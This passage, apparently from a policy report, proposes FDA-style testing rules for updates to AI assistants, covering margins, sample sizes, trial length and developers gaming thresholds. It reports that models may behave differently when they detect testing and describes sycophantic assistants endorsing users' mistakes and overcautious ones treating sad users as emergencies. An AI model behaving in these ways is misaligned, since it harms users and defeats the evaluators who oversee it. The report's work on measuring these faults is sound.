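| Edit to the system prompt | Short test | It reaches everyone at once but is cheap to check |
| Crisis-response fix | Notice, then a short test within days | A delay could cost lives |
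| Same model on cheaper chips | Record only | The answers should stay the same |

Developers would object most to running the full test whenever they retrain a model's personality. OpenAI made five such updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and many of these updates are probably harmless. A developer with a good record could face lighter requirements under a plan agreed in advance, as drug companies do for manufacturing changes. Lighter requirements would be harder to justify for a memory feature, because a ten-minute scripted conversation won't reveal what an assistant does with six months of notes about someone's marriage.

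The exception for crisis fixes follows the drug rule on stronger warnings. Without limits, developers will label other changes as fixes, so the law could restrict the exception to prompt or filter changes that make the assistant more cautious about a listed danger, such as suicide. The short test afterwards would check whether the assistant had become too cautious. Innolitics notes that the FDA's discussion paper counts sending every patient to the emergency department as a harm. An assistant that answers any mention of sadness with a hotline number would have a similar fault.

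Besides changing chips, a developer can make serving cheaper by rounding the model's weights to fewer digits or sending easy questions to a smaller model. These two changes will alter the answers, so a short test makes sense.

Suppose a developer makes 63 changes in one year: one new base model, five rounds of personality retraining, one new memory feature, 40 prompt edits, six crisis fixes and 10 moves to cheaper hardware. A rule that covered every change would require 63 full tests, and a rule that covered only new base models would require one. The sorting above would require seven full tests and 46 short ones. If two of the short tests revealed a large shift, the number of full tests would rise to nine.

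### Splitting a change to avoid a test

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, raised this concern about the FDA's discussion paper, warning that makers may design products around category boundaries instead of the actual risk. It would prefer duties that rise gradually with risk. The short test makes duties somewhat more gradual, but its two-point threshold is still a sharp cutoff.

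Suppose a developer wants a more agreeable assistant and knows that the change will raise the rate of endorsed mistakes from 8% to 14%. One update would far exceed the two-point limit. The developer could instead make four prompt edits a week apart, each adding 1.5 points:

| Version | Rate of endorsed mistakes | Change from previous version | Change from last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
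| Last fully tested | 8% | | |
| Edit 1 | 9.5% | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Edit 2 | 11% | +1.5 | +3 |
| Edit 3 | 12.5% | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Edit 4 | 14% | +1.5 | +6 |

If the rule compares each version only with the previous one, the developer can finish the series of edits within a month without ever taking a full test. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one prevents this, because the second edit pushes the total change over the limit and the developer has to stop. This comparison also catches slow drift that nobody intended.

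A developer could also split the change between components, such as the prompt and a filter. If each component were assessed separately, both parts might seem too small to matter. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole assistant, including all changes since the last full test.

Each full test gives the developer a new reference version, so small increases can add up from one test to the next. If the rate may rise by two points at each full test and the developer runs four a year, it can still climb by eight points in a year. The law can prevent this by setting a fixed limit, such as 10%, that applies whichever version is the reference. Fibresolve's maker faced a similar limit when its update had to meet the original targets.

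The developer would have to keep the reference version in working order, which costs money once users have been moved to a newer version. Storing the reference version's test results is cheaper, but they are useful only while the questions stay secret. When the tester replaces leaked questions, it has to run the reference version on the new ones.

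## Choosing the evidence a release must show

A developer whose change requires a full test needs to know which results will allow the release. US law requires a drug maker to use "adequate and well-controlled" studies to show that its product works, and a federal regulation lists the features of such a study. Most of these features can also be used in tests of AI assistants, where some are much cheaper to include.

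### What a well-controlled study guards against

People often start using a product when they feel bad, and many would have felt better a month later without it. A control group shows how many people improve without the product. The regulation accepts several kinds of control, including a placebo, no treatment, a different dose and an existing treatment. A new version of an assistant can be compared with the current version to see whether the update makes things worse, or with no assistant to see whether the product is good for people at all. A rule about updates mainly needs the first comparison.

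Random assignment guards against existing differences between the two groups. If a company offers a warmer version of a model to anyone who wants it, lonely people may be more likely to choose it. The company could then find that people using that version are lonelier than other users, even if the version didn't cause their loneliness.

Blinding keeps expectations from affecting the results. A patient who knows she has the real pill may report feeling better because she expects to, and a doctor who knows may also judge that she has improved. Developers can easily hide which version of a model a person is using, though some users will recognise a familiar style.

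Researchers also have to choose the main outcome before they see any data. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and the product affects none of them, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. A company that picked its main outcome afterwards could often report a benefit that was only due to chance.

### The evidence available for an assistant

Developers have quicker sources of evidence than a trial. The table ranks the main ones by how directly they measure what happens to people, starting with the least direct. The costs are rough estimates for one release.

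| Evidence | What it measures | Cost | Time | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored prompts | Answers to fixed questions | Hundreds of dollars | Hours | Misses effects that build up over a conversation |
| Simulated users | Behaviour over many turns | Thousands of dollars | About a day | Real people behave differently |
| Expert judgement | Whether specialists find the answers sound | $75,000 for 750 hours | Days to weeks | Experts can overlook a fault they weren't asked about |
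| A/B test on satisfaction | What users like | Little | One or two weeks | Rewards flattery |
| Randomised trial on wellbeing or beliefs | Changes in people | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | One to several months | Too small to detect rare harms |

Scored prompts are the easiest tests to repeat, so they suit comparisons between versions of a model. According to the FDA's summary of its November 2024 advisory committee meeting on generative AI, a speaker named Badano noted that standard datasets allow large-scale comparisons but risk overfitting. A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the test questions without improving it elsewhere. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

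Testing single answers can also understate an assistant's influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports randomised experiments in which GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions about three percentage points (41%) more through conversation than through one static message. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Testers can address this problem cheaply with simulated users. A second model plays a person who, say, grows more convinced over 30 messages that his neighbours are spying on him, and the tester counts how often the assistant agrees. But a simulated user may be clearer and more cooperative than a real one. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), a randomised trial with 1,298 people, found evidence of this. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to name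 a likely condition and decide what to do. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group using any method they chose. Neither the usual medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

Experts can find faults that nobody has written a test for. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop the therapy chatbot Therabot, told an FDA committee how clinical experts had rated successive versions in simulated conversations. Jacobson reports in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health* that they judged fewer than 15% of responses appropriate when the team trained the model on psychotherapy transcripts, and over 85% when it used expert-written dialogues. An earlier version, trained on posts from mental health forums, had learnt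 to reinforce depressive talk. These ratings helped the team choose its training data, but they couldn't show whether patients would recover.

### Why satisfaction misleads when the fault is flattery

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, as when a cancer trial measures tumour shrinkage instead of survival. It is useful only if changes that improve the surrogate tend to improve the outcome too. User satisfaction can be a poor surrogate for benefit, because making a model more flattering can raise users' satisfaction while harming them.

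Suppose the user expresses a mistaken belief in one conversation in ten, and users approve of 85% of the answers that endorse the belief but 60% of those that correct it. If a new version of the model endorses 40% of these beliefs instead of 8%, its overall approval rating will rise by 0.8 percentage points (10% × 32% × 25 points). A company that released whichever version scored higher would therefore release the more flattering one, and would later reject a fix because it lowered the rating by the same amount.

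Cheng and colleagues (2025) observed this conflict in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments with 1,604 people, sycophantic answers made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to resolve it. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

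User satisfaction is still worth measuring, because a version people can't stand is of little use to them, but satisfaction can't count as evidence that an assistant is honest.

### What trials on people have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

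People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The effects of the assigned conditions were more mixed. Voice initially seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage faded at high levels of use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether people would have been better off without one. But the trial shows that a developer can run a randomised test of a design choice on about a thousand people within weeks.

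The UK's AI Security Institute has studied how people respond when a model seeks a relationship with them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,532 people in total. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to vary how relationship-seeking it was, much as a drug trial varies the dose between groups. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions became less enjoyable, yet signs of attachment grew and people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of extensive use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

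People in these trials became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking rather than extremely so. A tester who scored models only on how strongly they sought a relationship would have ranked the risks wrongly. Before a law relies on a score, somebody should test several versions of a model with different scores on people and check whether the higher-scoring ones do more harm.

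Longer exposure doesn't always produce a larger effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A regulator that knew only the effect of the single conversation might have expected eight weeks of hidden bias to greatly change people's political views. The experiment covered one policy and occasional arguments, so it is weak evidence about an assistant that praises its user every day.

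Researchers also have to decide whether a change in opinion matters if people don't act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that measured both attitudes and actions, partly to learn whether studies of attitudes alone can be trusted. Conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. Studies of sycophancy could use a follow-up survey to find out whether people who feel more certain after a conversation actually quit the job or send the angry letter.

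### The FDA's committee on mental health chatbots

In November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, covered trial design in *Clinical Trials for Generative AI Mental Health Interventions*. She explained that researchers first choose between showing that a product is better than its comparator (superiority) and showing that it isn't worse by more than a set amount (non-inferiority). They also have to choose the comparator, for which she listed a placebo, a waiting list, usual care and treatment by a human.

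The choice of comparator can greatly change the result. Jacobson told the committee that Therabot had an effect on depression of 0.90 standard deviations, which would put the average treated person ahead of about 82% of the control group. The trial gave 106 people the chatbot for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know that they aren't getting help, so the comparison combines the effect of the therapy with the effects of attention and hope. Comparing Therabot with a friendly chatbot that offered no therapy would have been a stricter test. The 51% fall in symptoms that Reason praised is a before-and-after figure, so it also includes any recovery that would have happened without the chatbot.

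Areán wants trials to report the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to use a product for one more to be harmed. If 1.5% of people come to harm with the new version and 1% with the old one, the number is 200. That means two extra cases in a clinic with 400 patients and 500,000 for an assistant with 100 million users. Areán would also count conversational errors, look for groups that the treatment fails, and retest a chatbot if it starts producing new kinds of interaction.

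Jacobson argued against reviewing individual products because models improve within months, so a product is almost certainly obsolete by the time a regulator approves it. He urged the FDA to review the organisation that makes the product instead. He also warned that strict rules for official applicants would penalise open developers and leave alone the general-purpose assistants that millions of people already use for mental health support. Jacobson has an interest in the rules for therapy chatbots, but this warning doesn't depend on that interest.

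The FDA explored a similar approach in its precertification pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022. It looked at whether it could assess the quality of nine software companies and then require less of their individual products, and concluded that it would need new legal powers to do so. Assessing a company can also miss problems in a particular release. A reviewer who visited OpenAI in early 2025 would have found skilled researchers and several stages of testing, but OpenAI still released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A good record might justify a lighter test for some updates, but it can't replace evidence about the version people will use.

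### The 2026 discussion paper

The discussion paper that the FDA released in August 2026 begins by ranking risk on two axes. The first runs from giving information to directing the user's actions, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to acting alone. The second is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In examples quoted by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice about whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain is high risk.

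The FDA judges how directive an answer is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI-enabled medical device oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't change this. Testers of AI assistants could likewise count an enthusiastic answer to a plan to stop medication as an endorsement, even if it ends with a disclaimer.

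A general-purpose assistant has no single place on this grid, because the same user may ask it about both a rash and insulin. A testing rule could place topics on the grid and require better test results for the dangerous ones.

The paper's physician-style tests resemble an earlier proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard in a medical journal. According to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, they said it was infeasible to evaluate every possible interaction before approval and recommended regular assessment and supervised practice. Medical schools also can't examine a student on every patient she will meet.

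The FDA's first stage is benchmarking, which has ten elements grouped under safety, clinical proficiency, generalizability and, for some devices, the ability to act safely as an agent. Several would suit an ordinary AI assistant. One tests how early in a conversation the device recognises an emergency, and penalises both false reassurance and needless alarm. Another tests whether the device stays within its limits under emotional manipulation, and counts excessive refusal as a failure. Others cover false confidence, long conversations, and users with different dialects or levels of literacy.

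The second stage, clinical confirmation, offers five methods in increasing order of rigour:

1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Let it run beside normal care, with its outputs hidden from staff.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA is also considering what to compare a device with, such as a panel of clinicians or the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be no care at all. The comparison with no care matters for assistants because a mediocre answer at 3 a.m. may be better than having nobody to talk to. But it could be used to justify releasing almost anything, so it is a poor standard for an update when the current version is available for comparison.

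The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this trade for devices before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. Innolitics would welcome the trade because premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it has revenue, but Innolitics sells services to such companies. The largest developers of AI assistants, however, could easily afford the studies.

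Little of this is close to becoming law, and formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. At least one language-model device may already have passed review, although MedTech Dive reported that none had. Innolitics cites UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, which it describes as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. There is much less to test in that design than in an assistant.

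The FDA received competing advice in more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It also objects to testing for general "competency", a term that might imply human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Testing specific tasks is good advice for assistants too. "Good judgement" is hard to measure, but a tester can count how often an assistant notices that a user has described an overdose.

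*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. The argument is stronger for a consumer assistant, which has no doctor between it and the user. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* covers a more basic worry among some lawyers, who question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

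### How to show that a version is not worse

A rule for updates will usually require non-inferiority, since a developer shouldn't have to prove that every new version is more honest than the last. If the rule only required "no statistically significant increase" in endorsed mistakes, a developer could get a worse version through more easily by running a smaller test. Suppose a developer tested each version on 200 conversations and found 16 endorsements from the old one and 24 from the new one. The rate would have risen from 8% to 12%, but with so few conversations the difference wouldn't be significant, and the new version would pass.

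A better rule sets a margin, the largest increase it will tolerate, and makes the developer rule out anything larger. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of increases compatible with the results, and the version passes only if the whole range lies below the margin. With a margin of two percentage points, results for an old version that endorses 8% of mistakes might look like this:

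| Conversations per version | New version's rate | Range for the increase, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12% | −1.9 to 9.9 | Fail |
| 1,000 | 8.5% | −1.9 to 2.9 | Fail |
| 5,000 | 8.5% | −0.6 to 1.6 | Pass |
| 5,000 | 9.2% | 0.1 to 2.3 | Fail |

The developer now has a reason to test more, because a small test usually fails. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses similar reasoning. Before the experiment, it set the smallest persuasive effect that would matter. When models that hadn't been told to persuade anyone showed no significant effect, it could also report that the confidence interval excluded an effect of that size.

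Careless grading can make even a well-chosen margin unreliable. Suppose an AI grader misses 30% of real endorsements and wrongly flags 20% of honest answers. If the true rate rises from 8% to 12%, the measured rate will rise from 24% to 26%, half the true increase. In its discussion paper, the FDA expects human judges to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and it expects the same of a language model used as a judge. The grader's accuracy matters as much as its independence, so people should check a sample of its decisions, and the tester should include a version of the model deliberately instructed to flatter. If the test can't tell that version from the current one, its results shouldn't count.

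### A specimen set of gating evidence

The following tests would apply to any change that requires full testing. They compare the new version with the last fully tested one, both run as the complete product, including memory and filters. The new version fails if the confidence interval for the increase in harm reaches the margin.

| Outcome | Test | Margin | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a user's mistake | 5,000 unseen scripted conversations | 2 points, and never above 10% | Outside tester |
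| Misses signs that a user is in danger | 5,000 simulated conversations of at least 20 turns | 1 point | Outside tester, with clinicians |
| Treats a sad but safe user as an emergency | 5,000 more such conversations | 2 points | Outside tester, with clinicians |
| Gives a dangerous dose of a common medicine | 5,000 unseen questions | 1 point | Outside tester |
| Makes people lonelier or more dependent on it | Blinded randomised trial | 0.1 standard deviations on either measure | University or research contractor |

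The regulator would assign the outside tester, who would keep the questions secret. According to WSGR, the FDA asks in its discussion paper whether third parties could hold confidential test sets. The developer would pay for the tests and could run its own beforehand, but only the tester's results would count.

The margins are judgements, and a legislature could choose others. If 10% of an assistant's 100 million users are already above the level at which dependence becomes a problem, a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to about 12%, or nearly two million more people. A tighter margin would protect more users but require a much larger trial.

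If the current version's failure rates on the four scripted tests are 8%, 2%, 5% and 1%, about one in ten new versions with the same rates would fail at least one test by chance. The rule could allow a single retest with 5,000 new conversations and judge the version on all 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred such versions would then be stopped.

Developers must not be able to discard a failed attempt and start again. A version that has really become two points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing the first test in one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Each attempt takes a few hours and costs little, so a determined company could make 20 in a week. The tester should register every attempt before it begins and publish the result, even if the developer abandons the version.

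## Setting the number of people and the length of the test

A rule that requires a trial on people, such as one that measures loneliness and dependence, has to specify how many people take part and for how long. Drug regulators faced the same decision for medicines that patients take for years, and the guideline they agreed on is the closest thing in drug regulation to a minimum testing period.

### What regulators ask of long-term drugs

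Regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States settled the guideline, known as ICH E1, in October 1994. The American edition is the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). ICH E1 covers drugs that people take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that don't threaten their lives. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) gives these figures:

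| Time on the drug | Patients | What regulators expect to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including short trials | About 1,500 | The rate of early side effects that reach about 1% of patients within three months |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | Whether common side effects become more or less frequent, and delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5–5% |
| At least a year | 100 | If nobody has a serious side effect, that the true one-year rate is no more than 3% |

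The regulators chose six months because the available evidence suggested that most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. They also worried that a few serious ones might take longer to appear, so they wanted some patients to stay on the drug for a year. They acknowledged that the number followed for a year was largely a judgement, based on statistics and practicality. They didn't expect trials to measure side effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000.

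These figures are recommendations, and many drugs reach the market without meeting them. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 154 medicines for chronic use that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023, excluding those for rare diseases. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, they reported that 54% met the six-month recommendation and 73% the one-year recommendation. For medicines approved between 2000 and 2010, the figures in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* were 82% and 80%. Some of the fall may come from missing data, because Bouwman and colleagues couldn't find six-month figures for 57 medicines. Of the other 97, 83 had at least 300 patients on the drug for six months.

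Bouwman and colleagues give the guideline's minimum total as 1,000 patients and say the guideline includes no rationale for its thresholds. The guideline's figure is about 1,500 (Japan accepted as few as 500), and it includes brief reasons for the six-month and one-year groups.

The one-year group makes ICH E1 resemble a minimum testing period, because a company can't replace 100 patients who take a drug for a year with 1,200 who take it for a month. But the guideline let European companies submit the one-year data after approval, while the United States and Japan wanted it before.

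### Why an assistant needs more than 1,500 people

ICH E1 lists circumstances that call for a larger or longer study, and the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) adds two more. Nearly all of them apply to a general-purpose assistant:

| Reason to study more people, or for longer | Case of an assistant |
|---|---|
| Similar products suggest that harm appears late or grows | Attachment grew over four weeks in trials of relationship-seeking chatbots |
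| Regulators need the rate of a known but rare harm | Psychosis and suicide |
| The benefit is small, reaches few users or rests on a surrogate endpoint | Developers often judge updates by approval ratings |
| The product may add to a problem that is already common | Many users are in distress anyway |
| The users are healthy (FDA) | Most users aren't seeking treatment |
| A safe and effective alternative exists (FDA) | Often the current version |

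The guideline also accepts a smaller study when few people will use the drug. A similar exception might help the maker of a chatbot for one rare disease, but it wouldn't help OpenAI, whose products have many users.

The FDA recommends that only people who have taken repeated doses count towards the 1,500, because many serious side effects don't appear after one dose. Likewise, a million people who each ask an assistant for one recipe provide little evidence about people who talk to it every night. A testing rule should therefore set a minimum amount of use per person as well as a number of users.

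### The rule of three

The guideline's 3% figure follows from a simple calculation called the rule of three. Suppose a drug harms a share p of the people who take it. The chance that one patient escapes harm is 1 − p, so the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a trial finds no harm, researchers can reject any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

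(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula for groups of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero.

If no patient in a trial of 100 people has the side effect, the trial rules out rates above 3% with 95% confidence. The limit falls to 0.5% with 600 people, which is the lowest rate the six-month group should cover under the guideline, and to 0.2% with 1,500 people.

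A trial in which 1,500 people came to no harm would still be compatible with harm to 0.2% of users. For a drug with 50,000 patients, that is 100 people. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), so 0.2% would be 2.4 million people.

The rule also works only when the count is zero. Severe liver damage rarely happens without a cause, so the FDA treats well-documented cases in a drug trial as a warning even if the trial has no control group. When a problem is already common among the patients, the FDA wants a control group to show whether the drug has made it more common. People also become psychotic or suicidal without using a chatbot, so a test of an assistant has to compare two versions.

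### How many people it takes to compare two versions

The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of the harm with the current version and p₂ the rate with the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, detecting a small increase takes a very large number of people.

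OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates that can be used in this formula. The company estimated that each week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites the first figure along with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which implies about 560,000 people a week.

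To detect a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0006995 + 0.0013980) / 0.0007², or about 33,600 people per group. The other cases work out as follows:

| Sign in a given week | Current rate | People per group to detect a doubling | A 50% rise | A 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 33,600 | 112,000 | 2.35 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 15,600 | 52,000 | 1.1 million |
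| Heightened attachment | 0.15% | 15,600 | 52,000 | 1.1 million |

Even the smallest of these groups is several times larger than a typical phase III drug trial. The FDA describes a "large, simple, safety study", which measures a few outcomes in a great many patients, but says companies would mostly run such a study after approval.

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can easily test on this many people. If OpenAI gave a new version to 1% of ChatGPT's users, 12 million people would have it. For an assistant with 300 million weekly users, 1% is three million people, enough to detect a 10% rise in any row of the table. The group given the new version could be even smaller, because the formula assumes two groups of equal size and the other 99% of users can all serve as the comparison. That group would then need about 1.24 million people to detect a 10% rise in signs of psychosis.

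However, OpenAI's estimates measure what users write, not harm. The rate of suicidal conversations would rise if an update made people more willing to confide in the assistant, even if nobody was worse off. An update that made the assistant more likely to endorse delusions could harm people who were already ill without changing the number who showed signs of psychosis.

So a tester should also check how the assistant responds to people in distress. Suppose the current version handles 8% of these conversations badly and the new version handles 12% badly. The formula requires about 880 conversations per version, each with a different person. If 0.07% of users have such a conversation in a given week, each version would need 1.25 million users to supply that many in a week. Simulated users could supply them overnight without putting anyone at risk, and the tester could use the real conversations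 to check that the simulation was realistic.

### Harms that take time

A large developer can recruit enough users within a week to detect many rare harms, if those harms appear quickly. Having many users helps much less in detecting dependence on an assistant, which may take weeks or months to develop.

Counting exposure in user-weeks can hide this difference. A test of 120,000 people for one week and a test of 10,000 people for 12 weeks both produce 120,000 user-weeks, but only the longer test can detect a problem that starts in the fifth week of use. The FDA warns that dividing the number of harms by total exposure time assumes a constant risk throughout the study. Where the risk may change, the agency recommends analysing when each harm occurred.

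The next table gives the smallest increase that tests of different lengths have an 80% chance of detecting. For the quick harm, it uses the rate of possible psychosis or mania in the first week. For the slow harm, it assumes that 1% of people on the current version are dependent on it throughout, and that the new version makes some others dependent too. None of these others become dependent in the first 30 days. After that, half of those remaining become dependent every 60 days, so half are dependent by day 90. Researchers send everyone a questionnaire on the last day of the test.

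| Test | 1,500 people per version | 50,000 per version | 3 million per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick harm, 7 days or longer | About a tenfold rise | 80% rise | 9% rise |
| Slow harm, 7 days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Slow harm, 30 days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Slow harm, 90 days | 2.6 points | 0.37 points | 0.05 points |
| Slow harm, 180 days | 1.6 points | 0.22 points | 0.03 points |

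The percentage points refer to the share of all users who would eventually become dependent because of the new version. A 90-day test of 1,500 people would therefore miss an update that eventually made 1% of users dependent, or 12 million people for ChatGPT. A 90-day test of 50,000 people would very probably detect it, but a 30-day test of three million would not.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody becomes dependent in the first 30 days. Suppose instead that the harm begins on the first day and half of those affected are dependent by day 60. Then a one-week test of three million people and a 90-day test of 50,000 could both detect an eventual increase of about 0.3 points. More users can make up for a shorter test only if some of the harm begins early. Nobody has measured well when harm from assistants begins, so the first long trials should record when problems start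 as well as how many people have them.

Tests for common and gradual effects need a modest number of people. The specimen trial of loneliness and dependence has a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. If the new version is no worse than the old one, the developer needs about 1,570 people per version for an 80% chance of passing on one measure, and about 2,100 for the same chance of passing on both. Halving the margin would quadruple these numbers.

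The length is the harder requirement, because a developer can replace a version before a 90-day trial of it ends. As in the guideline's European arrangement, a law could base release on the first 30 days of results and require the developer to study the same people for another five months. If the later results were bad, the regulator could apply them to versions then in use that shared a feature with the tested version, such as long-term memory.

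### Novelty and drop-out

The first days of a test can be unrepresentative because people react to the change itself. Some enjoy a new style until it becomes familiar, while others resent losing the old one, as many ChatGPT users did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Researchers can look for these effects by plotting the difference between the two versions week by week. They can also include people who have never used the assistant and so are not used to the old version. A test should last at least seven days because people may use an assistant differently at weekends.

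In a longer test, some participants will stop using the assistant, and distressed people may be more likely to stop. Suppose 10,000 people use each version and 200 in each group become seriously distressed. Of these, 20% stop using the old version but 60% stop using the new one, perhaps because it upsets them. Researchers who survey only the people still using the assistant will find 160 cases with the old version and 80 with the new one. They may conclude that the new version halves the harm, when both versions had the same number of cases and more of the distressed people stopped using the new one.

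The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because people who have become dependent on an assistant are unlikely to leave. The remedy is to follow everyone who started the trial. The FDA wants drug companies to find out why each patient withdrew and says that vague entries such as "lost to follow-up" aren't helpful. It also asks them to follow anyone who leaves because of a serious safety problem until it resolves or stabilises. An assistant's developer would need participants' permission to contact them another way, such as by email, and some will have switched to a competitor's product.

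Patients also tend not to report certain effects unless someone asks. The FDA's examples include changes in mood and sexual function, for which it suggests targeted questionnaires. Users are probably also unlikely to report dependence on an assistant unless asked, because a person who talks to one for five hours a day may not think of it as a problem.

### Looking at the results too often

Developers can watch a test's results as they come in, which makes it tempting to stop when the results look good. If two versions are equally safe, a researcher who checks the data once has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of finding at least one to about 19%.

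The tester should be able to stop the test early if people are being hurt. A rule can allow this by having the tester check for harm at fixed intervals. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, so each one needs a stricter threshold than a single check would. With ten checks, a threshold of about 1% each time keeps the total chance of a false alarm near 5%. A version can still pass only when the test has reached its planned size and length.

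### Minors and other vulnerable groups

A version can be harmless on average and still be dangerous for a small group. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are minors, and an update doubles the rate of signs of psychosis among them but changes nothing for adults. If minors start with the same 0.07% rate as everyone else, the overall rate rises by only 5%. Detecting that rise among all users would take about 9.2 million people per version, whereas comparing minors separately would take 33,600 minors per version.

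Minors clearly warrant a separate test. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas. However, OpenAI may not know which users are minors, since children can lie about their age.

Other vulnerable people are even harder to identify in advance. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases of "AI psychosis" involved people in their first psychotic episode. Many of these people would have had no diagnosis before they became ill, so a trial couldn't recruit them as a group, and a screening question about past psychosis wouldn't keep them out. The percentage alone doesn't prove that first episodes carry a higher risk, because that depends on how common they are among all the centre's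 psychosis patients.

Before the test begins, the rule should name the groups to be compared. The FDA warns that comparing many groups makes false alarms more likely, as measuring multiple outcomes does.

### Errors in counting

Developers can't read millions of conversations, so they use classifiers, programs that flag conversations of a certain kind. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

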